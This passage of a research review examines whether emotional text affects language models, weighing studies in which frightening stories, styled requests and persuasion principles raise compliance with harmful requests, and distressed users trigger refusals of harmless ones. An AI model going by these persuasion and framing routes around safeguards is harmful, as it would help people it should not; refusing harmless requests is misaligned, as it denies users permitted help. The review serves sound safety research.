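*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 pairs of scenes that are much more closely matched. In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. His brother has secretly emptied the account in the emotional version, while the balance has grown by 4% in the neutral one. The characters, objects and length are almost the same. The collection also has 48 vivid scenes with nothing human at stake, such as a lathe cutting brass, to check that a model isn't merely responding to rich description.

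*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) used matched messages to test whether six commercial models would endorse a user's premature decision. The messages gave the same facts in a distressed, cold or neutral tone. According to one of the two AI judges, average endorsement rose from 27.9 with neutral messages to 41.8 with distressed ones, although Claude Opus showed no significant change. But the distress was the user's, so a model could respond to it without any mood of its own.

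*Under Pressure* (2026) shows how an unmatched text can mislead. In its coding task, the message meant to create pressure also says that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so a model that then takes a shortcut may just be acting on that permission.

### Emotion without emotional words

The anxious passages from 2023 repeat the word "anxious" and list symptoms like those in anxiety questionnaires, so a model could raise its score by matching words. To rule this out, Keeman wrote 96 scenes for *Whether, Not Which* (2026), each conveying an emotion without naming it. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate and a small urn next to a man's photograph.

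Keeman trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell emotional scenes from neutral ones using only a model's activations. The probes separated the two perfectly in all six models tested. Accuracy in identifying which of eight emotions a text conveyed was 1–7% lower for these scenes than for texts that used emotional words, and the drop was smaller in larger models.

So these models do not depend on words like "devastated" to detect emotion, but ordinary words can still reveal a lot about it. In the larger collection, a basic tool that scores text by its vocabulary could also tell the emotional scenes from the neutral ones to some extent, partly because of words like "death" and "died". Recognising grief is what Russell would call a cold process, which is different from being in a low mood.

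### An unrelated task

Testing whether the prompt also changes the model's behavior on an unrelated task is more direct. The bias questions were an early attempt at this, but prompts meant to induce anxiety changed the answers only slightly more than adding other text did.

The card-game experiment by Ho and colleagues is a better test in one respect, because its scenes did not name the emotion. Its manipulation check used ratings from 40 runs for each emotion. Anger was strong and consistent in these ratings, and sadness was the weakest emotion. Two models, Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, gave overlapping ratings for anger and sadness, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment. The other four passed the check but showed no consistent change in how they played.

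We would expect that combination if the ratings described the text and reflected no mood. It isn't proof, because emotion hardly changed how people gambled in the largest human experiment either. A null result would be more informative on a task where mood reliably changes people's behaviour, such as deciding whether to do a favour.

### What is left after neutral text

A mood should also outlast its cause, and some evidence suggests that traces of emotion persist in models. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found that probes could still detect the emotional tone of a message hundreds of tokens later. In the trauma experiment, GPT-4's score stayed high even when 300 words about a vacuum cleaner separated the story from the question.

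Neither result shows that a mood persisted, because the original text was still in the input, and a model can refer back to a story's emotion just as it can to a character's name. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that refusals, flattery and made-up facts also carry over from earlier in a conversation, refusals most strongly. A model that answers differently after an upsetting exchange may therefore only be continuing the pattern of its earlier replies.

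A stricter test would have the model read the story and write something neutral, then delete the story and give the model an unrelated task with only its own neutral writing left in the input. A person would still be upset after putting the book down, but an ordinary chatbot without a separate memory keeps nothing from a deleted text except its influence on what the chatbot wrote afterward. Any remaining effect would have to come from that writing.

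None of the experiments described here combines all these tests. A convincing one would use matched third-person scenes without emotional words, then a long neutral passage, then several different tasks unrelated to the scene. If the sad version still changed the model's choices in the same direction across those tasks, the effect would be hard to explain as the model merely continuing the story's tone. If only the questionnaire score changed, the result could be explained without supposing that the model had anything like a mood.

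## Does distressing text before a harmful request make models comply more often?

Distressing text before a harmful request probably makes models comply slightly more often. In the most direct test so far, Kuznetsov and colleagues found that models helped with 2.61% of harmful requests after a frightening story and 1.58% after an emotionally flat text, a difference of about one in every hundred requests. All five stories seem to have had this effect, so one odd text is unlikely to explain it. It is much less clear that distress caused the increase, because the stories were also full of danger and excitement.

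### Ten models, thirteen texts

Kuznetsov and colleagues took five frightening stories, six relaxation texts and two neutral texts from the experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues on GPT-4's anxiety scores. They gave each model all 520 AdvBench requests with each text as the system prompt, and again with no system prompt.

Kuznetsov and colleagues used plain requests, with no prompts crafted to defeat refusals. They call every harmful reply a "jailbreak", though other researchers usually keep that word for such prompts. They used an automatic classifier from HarmBench to label which replies were harmful.

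Five of the ten models have publicly available weights: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Command-R7B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4. The researchers accessed the other five through their developers' services: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.1. Most of the ten are small or fast models, not their developers' most capable ones.

| Text before the request | Replies | Harmful replies | Harmful compliance rate |
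|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxation | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stress | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Relaxation texts did not detectably change compliance compared with neutral texts (p = 0.84). Even if the distressing stories acted like a bad mood, the relaxation texts did not detectably protect against harmful compliance as a good mood might.

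### How large the effect is

The apparent size of the effect depends a lot on the measure used. After a stress story, 679 replies were harmful and 25,321 were not, which gives odds of 0.0268. After a neutral text, 164 were harmful and 10,236 were not, which gives odds of 0.0160. The odds ratio is therefore 1.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.41 to 1.99.

That odds ratio is close to the 1.9 for trolling after the hard quiz. But trolling rose by 14 percentage points, whereas harmful compliance rose by 1.03 points because it was so rare to begin with.

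Kuznetsov and colleagues also convert the odds ratio to Cohen's *d*:

*d* = ln(1.67) × √3/π ≈ 0.28

The conversion assumes that each reply reflects a hidden tendency to comply, and that the model gives a harmful answer when this tendency passes a threshold. On these assumptions, the stories shifted the tendency by 0.28 standard deviations, which the researchers call a small-to-medium effect.

A different measure, Cohen's *h*, compares the two percentages more directly and is only about 0.07, which is very small. The researchers rejected *h* because it shrinks differences between rare events. Their objection is reasonable, since a doubling from 1% to 2% gives an *h* of just 0.08.

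The estimated effect is smaller when the stress stories are compared with no text instead of neutral text. This is because models complied slightly less often after a neutral text than with no text, although that difference could easily be chance. Compared with no text, the stress stories raised harmful compliance by 0.80 points, an odds ratio of about 1.46. In a regression on the five open-weight models that accounted for differences between them, the odds ratio was 1.37 (1.07 to 1.75). The neutral texts are the better comparison for isolating emotion because they control for the presence of text, but the comparison with no text better estimates how much a frightening story in an otherwise empty system prompt raises harmful compliance.

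### Differences between models

| Model | No text | Neutral | Stress | Odds ratio, stress against neutral (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.12% | 1.25% | 3.77% | 3.09 (1.73 to 5.54) |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.54% | 0.87% | 2.27% | 2.66 (1.31 to 5.38) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38% | 0.19% | 0.42% | 2.21 (0.49 to 9.96) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77% | 0.77% | 1.65% | 2.17 (1.02 to 4.63) |
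| Command-R7B | 0.96% | 1.83% | 3.15% | 1.75 (1.06 to 2.90) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.54% | 1.54% | 2.50% | 1.64 (0.95 to 2.85) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.27% | 1.40 (0.29 to 6.75) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.12% | 6.44% | 8.69% | 1.38 (1.04 to 1.83) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.46% | 2.50% | 3.23% | 1.30 (0.83 to 2.03) |
| Phi-4 | 0.00% | 0.19% | 0.15% | 0.80 (0.15 to 4.37) |

(The paper gives the neutral and stress rates for only some models. The others here follow from its differences and odds ratios, and they add up to its totals.)

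Harmful compliance was higher after stress stories than after neutral texts in every model except Phi-4. The increase was statistically significant in five models: Qwen3-8B, Mistral Medium 3.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Command-R7B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the increase would remain clearly significant in Qwen3-8B, be borderline in Mistral Medium 3.1, and no longer be significant in the other three.

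Qwen3-8B complied with 3.77% of harmful requests after stress stories, three times its 1.25% rate after neutral texts. Part of that difference comes from an unusually low rate after neutral texts. With no text, the model complied with 2.12% of requests, so the stress stories did not quite double its usual rate. Gemma-3-12B complied slightly less often after stress stories than with no text.

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the safety training of GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast may partly resist emotional manipulation, but the data don't support much of a conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 2 harmful replies after neutral texts and 11 after stress stories, so the stress stories could have done anything from halving its odds of a harmful reply to raising them tenfold. The three models may refuse so reliably that 520 requests are too few to detect an effect of ordinary size.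 The ten odds ratios vary about as much as they would if the true ratio were the same for every model (p ≈ 0.33 in a standard test of heterogeneity).

### Five stories, used thousands of times

In their main test, the researchers treat the 26,000 stress replies as independent pieces of evidence, but the replies come from only five stories and 520 AdvBench requests, and the requests themselves overlap. *HarmBench* (2024), a paper on standardising such tests, reports that AdvBench contains only 58 distinct harmful behaviours once near-duplicates are merged.

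Replies that share a story may resemble each other, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual formula for the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of replies in each group and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same group. Each story had 5,200 replies, so even a ρ of 0.001 would give a design effect of about 6.2. The 26,000 replies would then be equivalent to about 4,200 independent ones.

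*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that accounting for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test but increased it by only 10% on another. If the standard error tripled here, the main test statistic would fall from 5.93 to just under 2, roughly the border of statistical significance.

But the experiment's design could allow a more precise estimate than the published one. The models answered the same requests after both kinds of text, so researchers could compare the responses to each request, as Miller recommends. This removes the noise that comes from some requests being easier to refuse than others. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not report this analysis, so their published interval could be too narrow or too wide.

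The paper lists a harmful compliance rate for each text, averaged over the five open-weight models, so each text can be treated as a single observation. The rates run from 3.23% to 4.19% for the short versions of the five stress stories and from 1.96% to 2.73% for the eight short neutral and relaxation texts, so the two groups don't overlap. If the type of text had no effect on compliance, the chance of the five stress stories having the five highest rates would be 1 in 1,287.

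This is much better evidence than the large number of replies, and it makes it unlikely that one or two unusual stories produced the result. But its strength depends on including the relaxation texts. If the five stories were compared with only the two neutral texts, they would take the top five places by chance one time in 21.

Nine of the thirteen texts also had a long version, and their results show a similar but less consistent pattern. The rate was 2.85% after the long military story, lower than the 3.04% after the long text about an autumn walk. The researchers found no detectable effect of length in their regression (odds ratio 0.98), although neither neutral text had a long version.

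### Whether more distress means more compliance

Kuznetsov and colleagues also argue that a model's measured distress predicts how often it complies. They compared the open-weight models' average scores on five questionnaires with the harmful compliance rates for all 22 versions of the texts. The correlation was at least 0.70 in absolute value for every questionnaire, and 0.75 for the one that measures stress overload.

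These figures mostly reflect a gap between two clusters of texts, although they look like a dose-response relationship in which more distress leads to more compliance. The ten stress texts have high distress scores and high compliance rates, and both are low for the other twelve. A straight line through two such clusters will fit well even if the scores don't predict compliance within either one.

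Here are the stress texts alone, with scores in standard deviations above the average for the whole experiment:

| Story | Stress score, short version | Harmful compliance | Stress score, long version | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car accident | 0.74 | 3.69% | 0.43 | 3.73% |
| Ambush | 0.82 | 4.19% | 1.22 | 4.54% |
| Natural disaster | 0.83 | 3.77% | 0.96 | 3.23% |
| Attack by a stranger | 0.80 | 4.12% | 0.62 | 3.42% |
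| Military | 1.08 | 3.23% | 1.15 | 2.85% |

Among these ten texts, the correlation between stress score and compliance is −0.08. The long ambush story has the highest score and the highest compliance rate, but the long military story has nearly the same score and the lowest rate. Among the twelve neutral and relaxation texts, the correlation is −0.56, so texts with higher stress scores tended to be followed by somewhat less compliance.

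The other questionnaires don't support the idea either. Within the stress texts, compliance correlates at −0.12 with depression, −0.30 with chronic worry, and −0.78 with current anxiety, which is the closest of the five measures to a passing mood. The last correlation is weak evidence, because the ten texts have nearly identical current-anxiety scores and it is the most extreme of five correlations.

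These results also don't prove that the amount of distress is irrelevant. With ten texts, the 95% confidence interval around −0.08 runs from about −0.67 to 0.58, and the ten texts are five stories, each in two lengths. Their compliance rates also differ only a little more than they would by chance, so there wasn't much variation for the scores to predict. A better test would use dozens of stories that range from mildly worrying to horrific.

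In a further analysis of 59,800 individual replies, each standard-deviation increase in distress was associated with an odds ratio of 1.15 to 1.20. The larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the distress score replaced the stress, neutral and relaxation labels in this regression and so could reflect the same gap between clusters. A regression with both the label and the score would show whether distress predicts anything the label doesn't.

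The military story scored highest on stress overload without producing the most compliance. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the mixture of emotions matters more than their intensity, citing the ambush story's high scores for both depression and anxiety. But the military story scored about as high on both, and they acknowledge that five stories are too few to map the relationship.

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested models on spoken harmful requests with the same words and speaker but different emotions. Some emotions led to many more unsafe replies than others. Moderate expressions of an emotion were often riskier than strong ones, so this study also found no simple dose-response pattern.

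### Distress, danger or excitement

The stories could have raised compliance for reasons other than distress. Several describe violence, which many harmful requests also involve. After a story about an ambush, a model may treat violence in a request as part of the same setting.

The results offer a little evidence that violence is not the whole explanation. The car accident and natural disaster stories involve no attacker, yet compliance after them averaged 3.6%, compared with 3.7% after the three stories of combat and assault. But all five stories involve physical danger, so threatening subject matter in general could still explain the effect. If the stories increased help with violence but not with fraud, subject matter would be the more likely cause, but the paper does not break down the results by type of request.

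The design also can't separate valence from arousal, because the stress stories are unpleasant and highly arousing, while the relaxation texts are pleasant and calm. The set has no sad but calm text, such as a quiet account of a funeral, and no pleasant but exciting one, such as the last minute of a race that the narrator wins. If the race raised harmful compliance as much as the ambush did, the cause would be arousal rather than negative emotion. If the funeral also raised compliance, unpleasantness would matter even without high arousal.

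Psychologists have disagreed about how to choose stimuli for this kind of experiment. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) criticises researchers for seldom accounting for how they sampled their stimuli. Doing so here would mean using many more stories and analysing the variation between them. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives more weight to choosing stimuli whose effects must come from the supposed cause. Isolating the cause is the more serious problem here, because a hundred more stories about ambushes and hurricanes would show that frightening stories reliably raise compliance, but not whether fear, danger or excitement was responsible. Keeman's matched scenes would be more useful, though nobody seems to have placed them before harmful requests.

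### Mistakes by the judge

When harmful replies are this rare, a few wrong verdicts could matter. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench classifier with human raters on 596 replies. The classifier flagged 97% of the replies the raters judged harmful, but the raters judged about one in six of the flagged replies harmless. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) found that the classifier's verdicts matched human ones on 88% of another set of replies, compared with 92% for the best of the six judges tested.

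Gao suggests correcting a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. With a precision of 0.835, the gap between stress and neutral shrinks from 1.03 to 0.86 points, and the odds ratio barely changes.

This correction is probably too simple. Nearly half of the replies in Gao's sample were harmful, compared with fewer than 3% in this experiment, and false alarms make up a larger share of "harmful" verdicts when real cases are rare. The error rate could also differ between conditions. After a frightening story, a model might refuse in more dramatic language or continue the story, and the classifier might misjudge the reply because its input doesn't include the story.

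The classifier flagged 843 replies across the stress and neutral conditions. Two people could check these by hand in a few days, but Kuznetsov and colleagues don't report having done so.

### The closest thing to a replication

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same stories. The closest study is *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven older open-weight models system prompts describing five personality traits, including neuroticism, then sent them 50 AdvBench requests. Without an added attack, no model complied with any request under any of these prompts, so describing a neurotic personality had no visible effect.

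That is a weak contradiction, because a description of a personality differs from a story about an ambush. A rise of one percentage point would also be nearly impossible to detect with 50 requests per model.

The two teams' disagreement over Llama-3.1-8B is more puzzling. The model complied with 7.12% of requests in Kuznetsov and colleagues' experiment when there was no system prompt, but with none of the 50 in Park and colleagues' experiment. At a 7.12% rate, 50 refusals in a row would happen only about one time in forty. Park and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, a selected subset of the requests and a setting that removes randomness from the model's replies, and any of these could explain the difference. The baseline therefore depends on choices unrelated to emotion, and those choices can shift it by more than the stories did.

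System prompts mattered far more once Park and colleagues added jailbreaks. One attack searches for effective wording using the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. Its success rate against Llama-2-7B was 2% with no system prompt and 44% with the neurotic personality. A conscientious personality raised the rate even more, to 58%, so the increase was not specific to negative emotion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurotic personality lowered the rate from 90% to 72%.

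Everyday roles also had large effects. The baseline success rate was 14%. Asking a model to act as a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 points, and asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. So a system prompt can weaken refusals without being emotional.

The calm texts suggest that the frightening stories are not just another example of this, because all eight short calm texts produced similar rates and all five short stories produced higher ones. But the neutral texts cover only a legislature and a vacuum cleaner. A wider range of unemotional prompts, including roles and adventure stories, would give a better idea of how much refusals vary anyway.

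Exact wording can also matter. On another model, Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded 22% of the time with the original neurotic prompt and 37% on average with ten rewordings of it. The five traits kept the same order after rewording, so the prompt's meaning mattered too. Testing several rewordings of each frightening story would show whether both also matter for distress.

The effect of combining frightening stories with a jailbreak is unknown. It could be larger than one point, because jailbreaks leave many models much closer to the line between refusing and helping.

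### Null results on other tasks

Emotional text has had almost no effect in some large experiments on other tasks. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models apply fixed rules in health care, finance and education. In one case, an applicant for a new mortgage had a credit score of 672 when the rules required 680. Some prompts added a vivid story of hardship, and others added a neutral passage of similar length.

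The stories made practically no difference to approvals (*h* = 0.003), even though changing a relevant fact, such as the credit score, usually changed the models' decision. Telling the models to ignore the story also made little difference.

These results don't contradict the rise in harmful compliance, because a credit score is either above or below the threshold, whereas a model has to judge whether a request is too dangerous to answer. The comparison suggests that emotional text matters less when a rule settles the answer, and that its effect on harmful requests may come mostly from borderline cases. Testing this with Kuznetsov and colleagues' data would require knowing which requests changed from refusal to compliance.

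*Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, ran 28,000 trials in which five leading models from 2026 solved reasoning problems with positive, negative or neutral framing. Accuracy after positive and negative framing differed by 0.04 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −0.34 to 0.42.

Both kinds of emotional framing lowered accuracy by a little over a point compared with neutral prompts, though this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers then added irrelevant text with no emotion, and the results were consistent with simple distraction. Distraction can't easily explain the rise in harmful compliance, because the relaxation texts were just as irrelevant to the requests and had no such effect. A gripping story without distress would be a harder test, but nobody seems to have tried one on harmful requests yet. Nobody seems to have tested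 the original frightening stories on the leading models of 2026 either.

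## What happens when the emotion is in the user's own message?

Some small models answer fewer harmless questions when users say they are distressed, but there is no good evidence that the models comply with harmful requests more often. In the stress-story experiment, the emotion belonged to a narrator in the system prompt, and harmful compliance rose slightly. The EmoRSS experiment by Miao and colleagues put the emotion in the user's message instead. Other researchers have changed the tone of harmful requests or added reasons to agree to them. Some of those changes raised compliance, but negative emotion cannot explain the pattern.

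### A statement of distress before the request

Miao and colleagues took 512 requests, half harmless and half harmful, from four benchmarks. They wrote 48 first-person statements of distress, in six families, to place before the requests. Some named a feeling such as anxiety, while others described bodily symptoms, muddled thoughts, distress held in check, distress that builds up, or agitation in very short sentences. They paired each statement with a calm one of similar structure, so the experiment compares a distressed user with one who claims to be calm, not one who mentions no feelings.

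Before any model was tested, a human rater and GPT-4o scored 64 pairs of complete messages for distress on a five-point scale. They rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher, which confirms only that the text expresses distress.

They used half of the requests to develop a remedy and tested two models on the other half:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, calm user | 18.23% (22 of 128) | 5.73% (8 of 128) |
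| Harmless requests refused, distressed user | 21.35% (25 of 128) | 22.92% (27 of 128) |
| Harmful requests answered, calm user | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered, distressed user | 0% | 0.52% (1 of 128) |

(The percentages give equal weight to each benchmark, so they differ slightly from the counts, which follow from the separate rates for each benchmark.)

Llama-3.1-8B's three extra refusals could easily be due to chance. Even if distress turned three answers into refusals and no refusals into answers, the p-value would be 0.25. Qwen3-8B's 19 extra apparent refusals are unlikely to be due to chance, however many requests switched in each direction (p is at most ≈ 0.002).

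The harmful requests are less informative. Both models refused all of them from calm users, so distress could not have raised the refusal rate. The test could also have missed a small increase in compliance. A model that helped with 2% of harmful requests would still refuse 128 in a row about one time in thirteen.

### When an apology counts as a refusal

Miao and colleagues define over-refusal as the lack of a substantive answer, but they calculated the rates above with a simpler rule that counts any reply beginning with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and any short reply with such a phrase near the start. When the user has just said they feel awful, a kind reply may begin with "I'm sorry" and then answer the question. The researchers acknowledge that the rule wrongly counts such replies as refusals.

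They also sorted the replies to distressed users into direct answers, sympathetic answers, sympathetic replies that ignored the question, and explicit refusals. By this count, Llama-3.1-8B gave 25 explicit refusals, the same number as under the rule. Qwen3-8B gave only 8, plus 10 sympathetic replies that ignored the question, whereas the rule counted 27 refusals. At least nine of those 27 replies must therefore have answered the user.

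The true increase for Qwen3-8B is unclear because there is no matching breakdown for calm users. The rule is probably more accurate for them, since a model has little reason to apologise to a calm user. If so, Qwen3-8B failed to answer about 8 of the 128 harmless requests from calm users and 18 from distressed ones, a rise from 6% to 14%. The published rise from 5.73% to 22.92% is probably too large. Explicit refusals may not have increased at all, and much of the real increase may come from replies that offer sympathy instead of an answer.

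In a further test, Miao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the messages so that the distress ran through the whole request instead of appearing in a separate opening sentence. Sympathetic replies that ignored the question rose from 5 to 34 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10 to 36 for Qwen3-8B, although explicit refusals fell. The models left 33% and 31% of the harmless requests unanswered, respectively, up from 23% and 14%. Less clear wording may explain some of this increase, but the researchers did not rewrite the calm messages for comparison. Each model helped with 2 of 122 harmful requests.

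### What changes inside the model

Miao and colleagues also looked for a shift in the models' activations. At each layer, they trained a probe on requests from calm users to tell, from the activations just before the reply, whether the model would answer or refuse. They kept the layer where the probe worked best. The probe provides a direction, *w*, that points toward refusal. If *h* stands for the activations for one request, its position along that direction is

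*q* = *w* · *h* / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of *w* · *h* across the calm requests. When *q* goes up, the activations look more like those that come before a refusal.

Distress raised *q* for harmless requests by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.21 in Qwen3-8B. For harmful requests, the changes were −0.04 and 0.01. An increase the size of those for harmless requests should matter mainly when a model was already close to refusing. The increase may partly reflect sympathetic openings, since refusals and condolences often start with the same words.

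The researchers' remedy subtracts the average change that distress causes in 32 refusal-related features of the model's activations. Without scaling, this correction lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 22.92% to 18.75% and prevented one refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, so these features account for only part of the effect. When the researchers made the correction 10 times larger for Qwen3-8B and 20 times larger for Llama-3.1-8B, both refusal rates fell to 7.29%.

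The enlarged correction does more than undo an effect of emotion. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the refusal rate for calm users' harmless requests from 18.23% to 4.17%. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the number of harmful requests the model answered from one to four.

### Why distress might discourage an answer

A model may treat distress as information about the user. In one example from Miao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B explained to a calm user how to write a story that resembles a deception, but it refused a distressed user and suggested a mental health professional. In another, Qwen3-8B wrote a calm user a story about a character who uses heroin but did not write one for an anxious user.

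The first refusal looks like a plain mistake. The second is easier to defend, because anxiety combined with an interest in heroin could be a warning sign. The opening statement doesn't change the request, but it can reasonably change what a careful reader infers about the person asking. In that case, the user's emotion is an essential part of the decision, and we don't need to suppose that the model has a mood to explain the refusal.

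Evidence from more serious disclosures fits this explanation. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who mention suicidal thoughts, found that these disclosures can trigger a model's general refusal mechanism. When the researchers removed refusal directions from the activations, models refused much less but also acknowledged the risk of suicide or self-harm less often. The mechanisms for noticing danger and refusing to help therefore seem to overlap, so correcting one may weaken the other.

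People who use chatbots for mental health support have complained about being misread in this way. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one participant describes discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, until the chatbot cut the conversation short by saying it couldn't give medical advice. Another was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, and the chatbot replied that it could not break curses. Users and mental health professionals alike wanted chatbots to ask a clarifying question before refusing.

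### A narrator's fear and a user's distress

Qwen3-8B answered fewer harmless requests from distressed users, but it was also the model most affected by the stress stories, which tripled its odds of harmful compliance compared with neutral texts.

More compliance with harmful requests and worse answers to harmless ones together look a little like a bad mood in a person, who may troll more and do fewer favours. But the two effects come from different texts, and nobody has shown that one emotional text produces both in the same model. Kuznetsov and colleagues sent only harmful requests after their stories, so they could not see whether answers to harmless ones got worse too. The user's distress had no clear effect on harmful compliance.

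The difference is more likely to come from where the emotion appears and what the emotional text says. A story in the system prompt may set a role for the model, whereas a distressed user is someone it can comfort. The experiments also used different requests and judges. Researchers could separate these influences by putting the same story in the system prompt for some requests and in the user's message for others.

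### Eleven ways to ask for the same thing

A user can also express emotion through the style of the request. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) sampled 512 harmful requests from three collections and recast them in eleven styles, once with fixed templates and once by having GPT-4.1 rewrite each request freely. They tested 16 models, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was unethical.

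Their headline figures are large. On requests from HarmBench, the average success rate across the 16 models rose from 10.4% for the original requests to 19.8% with templates and 36.1% with free rewrites. The rates for individual styles are much lower:

| Style | MultiJail requests | HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| Curious | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Fearful | 6.9% | 13.2% |
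| Compassionate | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| Sad | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Polite | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Flattering | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Desperate | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Angry | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Threatening | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Scolding | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.7% | 2.3% |

(The rates for the original wording are averages of the published figures for the 16 models.)

No single style comes close to 36.1%. The most likely explanation is that the headline figures count a request as successful if any of its eleven versions worked. At least one of eleven attempts is more likely to succeed than a single attempt, even if style has no effect. For example, if each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. A fair comparison would test eleven unemotional rewordings of each original request.

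Individually, the fearful, curious and compassionate styles scored about two to three percentage points higher than the original wording on the first two sets. Most of the other styles scored lower. On the third set, JailbreakHub, every style scored between 9.7% and 12.8%, far below the 32.1% for the original wording.

Hostility explains this ranking of the eleven styles better than valence or arousal does, because the four hostile styles had the lowest rates on HarmBench. Valence and arousal explain it poorly, although Sun and colleagues have shifted refusals by steering models along those two axes. Fear is unpleasant, but it worked about as well as curiosity and compassion, which are not. Fear and anger are both high in arousal, but they were near opposite ends of the HarmBench results. Panda and Rai suggest that models have learned to associate gentle or vulnerable phrasing with legitimate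 requests. They also cite earlier work in which a cheerful, harmless context raised compliance.

Rewording a request can change refusal rates even without emotion. *Mood Matters* (2026), which is about grammatical mood, found that harmful requests were refused most often when phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). Harmless requests were also refused most often in those forms (25% and 30%). Curious requests are naturally phrased as questions, so some of their advantage may come from grammar.

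Panda and Rai tried to rule out such explanations by having GPT-4.1 restate the styled requests in neutral language, which sharply reduced harmful compliance. But on JailbreakHub, compliance averaged 5.7% for the neutral versions and 32.1% for the original requests, which had no added style, so the restatement must have removed something besides style.

Miao and colleagues found the reverse when they had Qwen3-8B restate distressed users' requests neutrally before answering. Harmful compliance rose from 0.52% to 7.81%, although the model had answered none of the harmful requests when a calm statement preceded the original wording. Paraphrasing can evidently raise or lower compliance by more than the few percentage points that separate a fearful request from a plain one.

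### Reasons to help

An emotional plea contains an argument as well as a feeling. To learn what the feeling adds, we need to know how much models respond to reasons and social pressure alone.

The largest experiment on this is *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026). They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, how to make six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt used one of seven principles of persuasion described by Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. A control prompt matched it in length, tone and context but left out the principle. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in all.

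Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, an odds ratio of about 1.9.

| Principle | What it relies on | Control | Persuasion | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted an easier request | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Authority | A respected expert is asking | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
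| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Scarcity | Time is short | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | The user has done a favour | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |

(The odds ratios follow from the rounded percentages.)

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, 19 of them statistically significant. The researchers warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on wording. Still, the most effective prompts needed strikingly little emotion. Praise, which comes closest to inducing a good mood in a person, and time pressure, which comes closest to inducing alarm, were among the least effective. Fear followed by relief, the human technique that depends most directly on emotion, was not among the seven principles tested.

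The baseline is much higher than in the stress-story experiment because Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which models sometimes helped and sometimes refused, and counted partial help, such as naming the chemicals without the quantities. Because the baselines differ, fairly close odds ratios (1.9 here and 1.67 for stress stories) correspond to very different rises in compliance, of 16 points and one point. If an odds ratio of 1.67 held for these borderline requests, a stress story would raise compliance from 35% to about 48%. It might not hold, but borderline requests would be a far more sensitive test of emotion than requests that models almost always refuse.

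These results make it harder to interpret any study in which an emotional message also gives the model a reason to help, because the reason alone could raise compliance. In the style experiment, desperate requests that gave little reason to help were less successful than the original wording on both MultiJail and HarmBench, which hints that pleading may not be especially persuasive in itself. A direct test would vary distress and reasons separately, so that some users are upset but give no reason and others calmly give the same reason an upset user would.

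Meincke and colleagues think models absorb these patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. In an interview, two of them described a finding that supports this explanation. A model is more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, but not if a survey of AIs does (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*).

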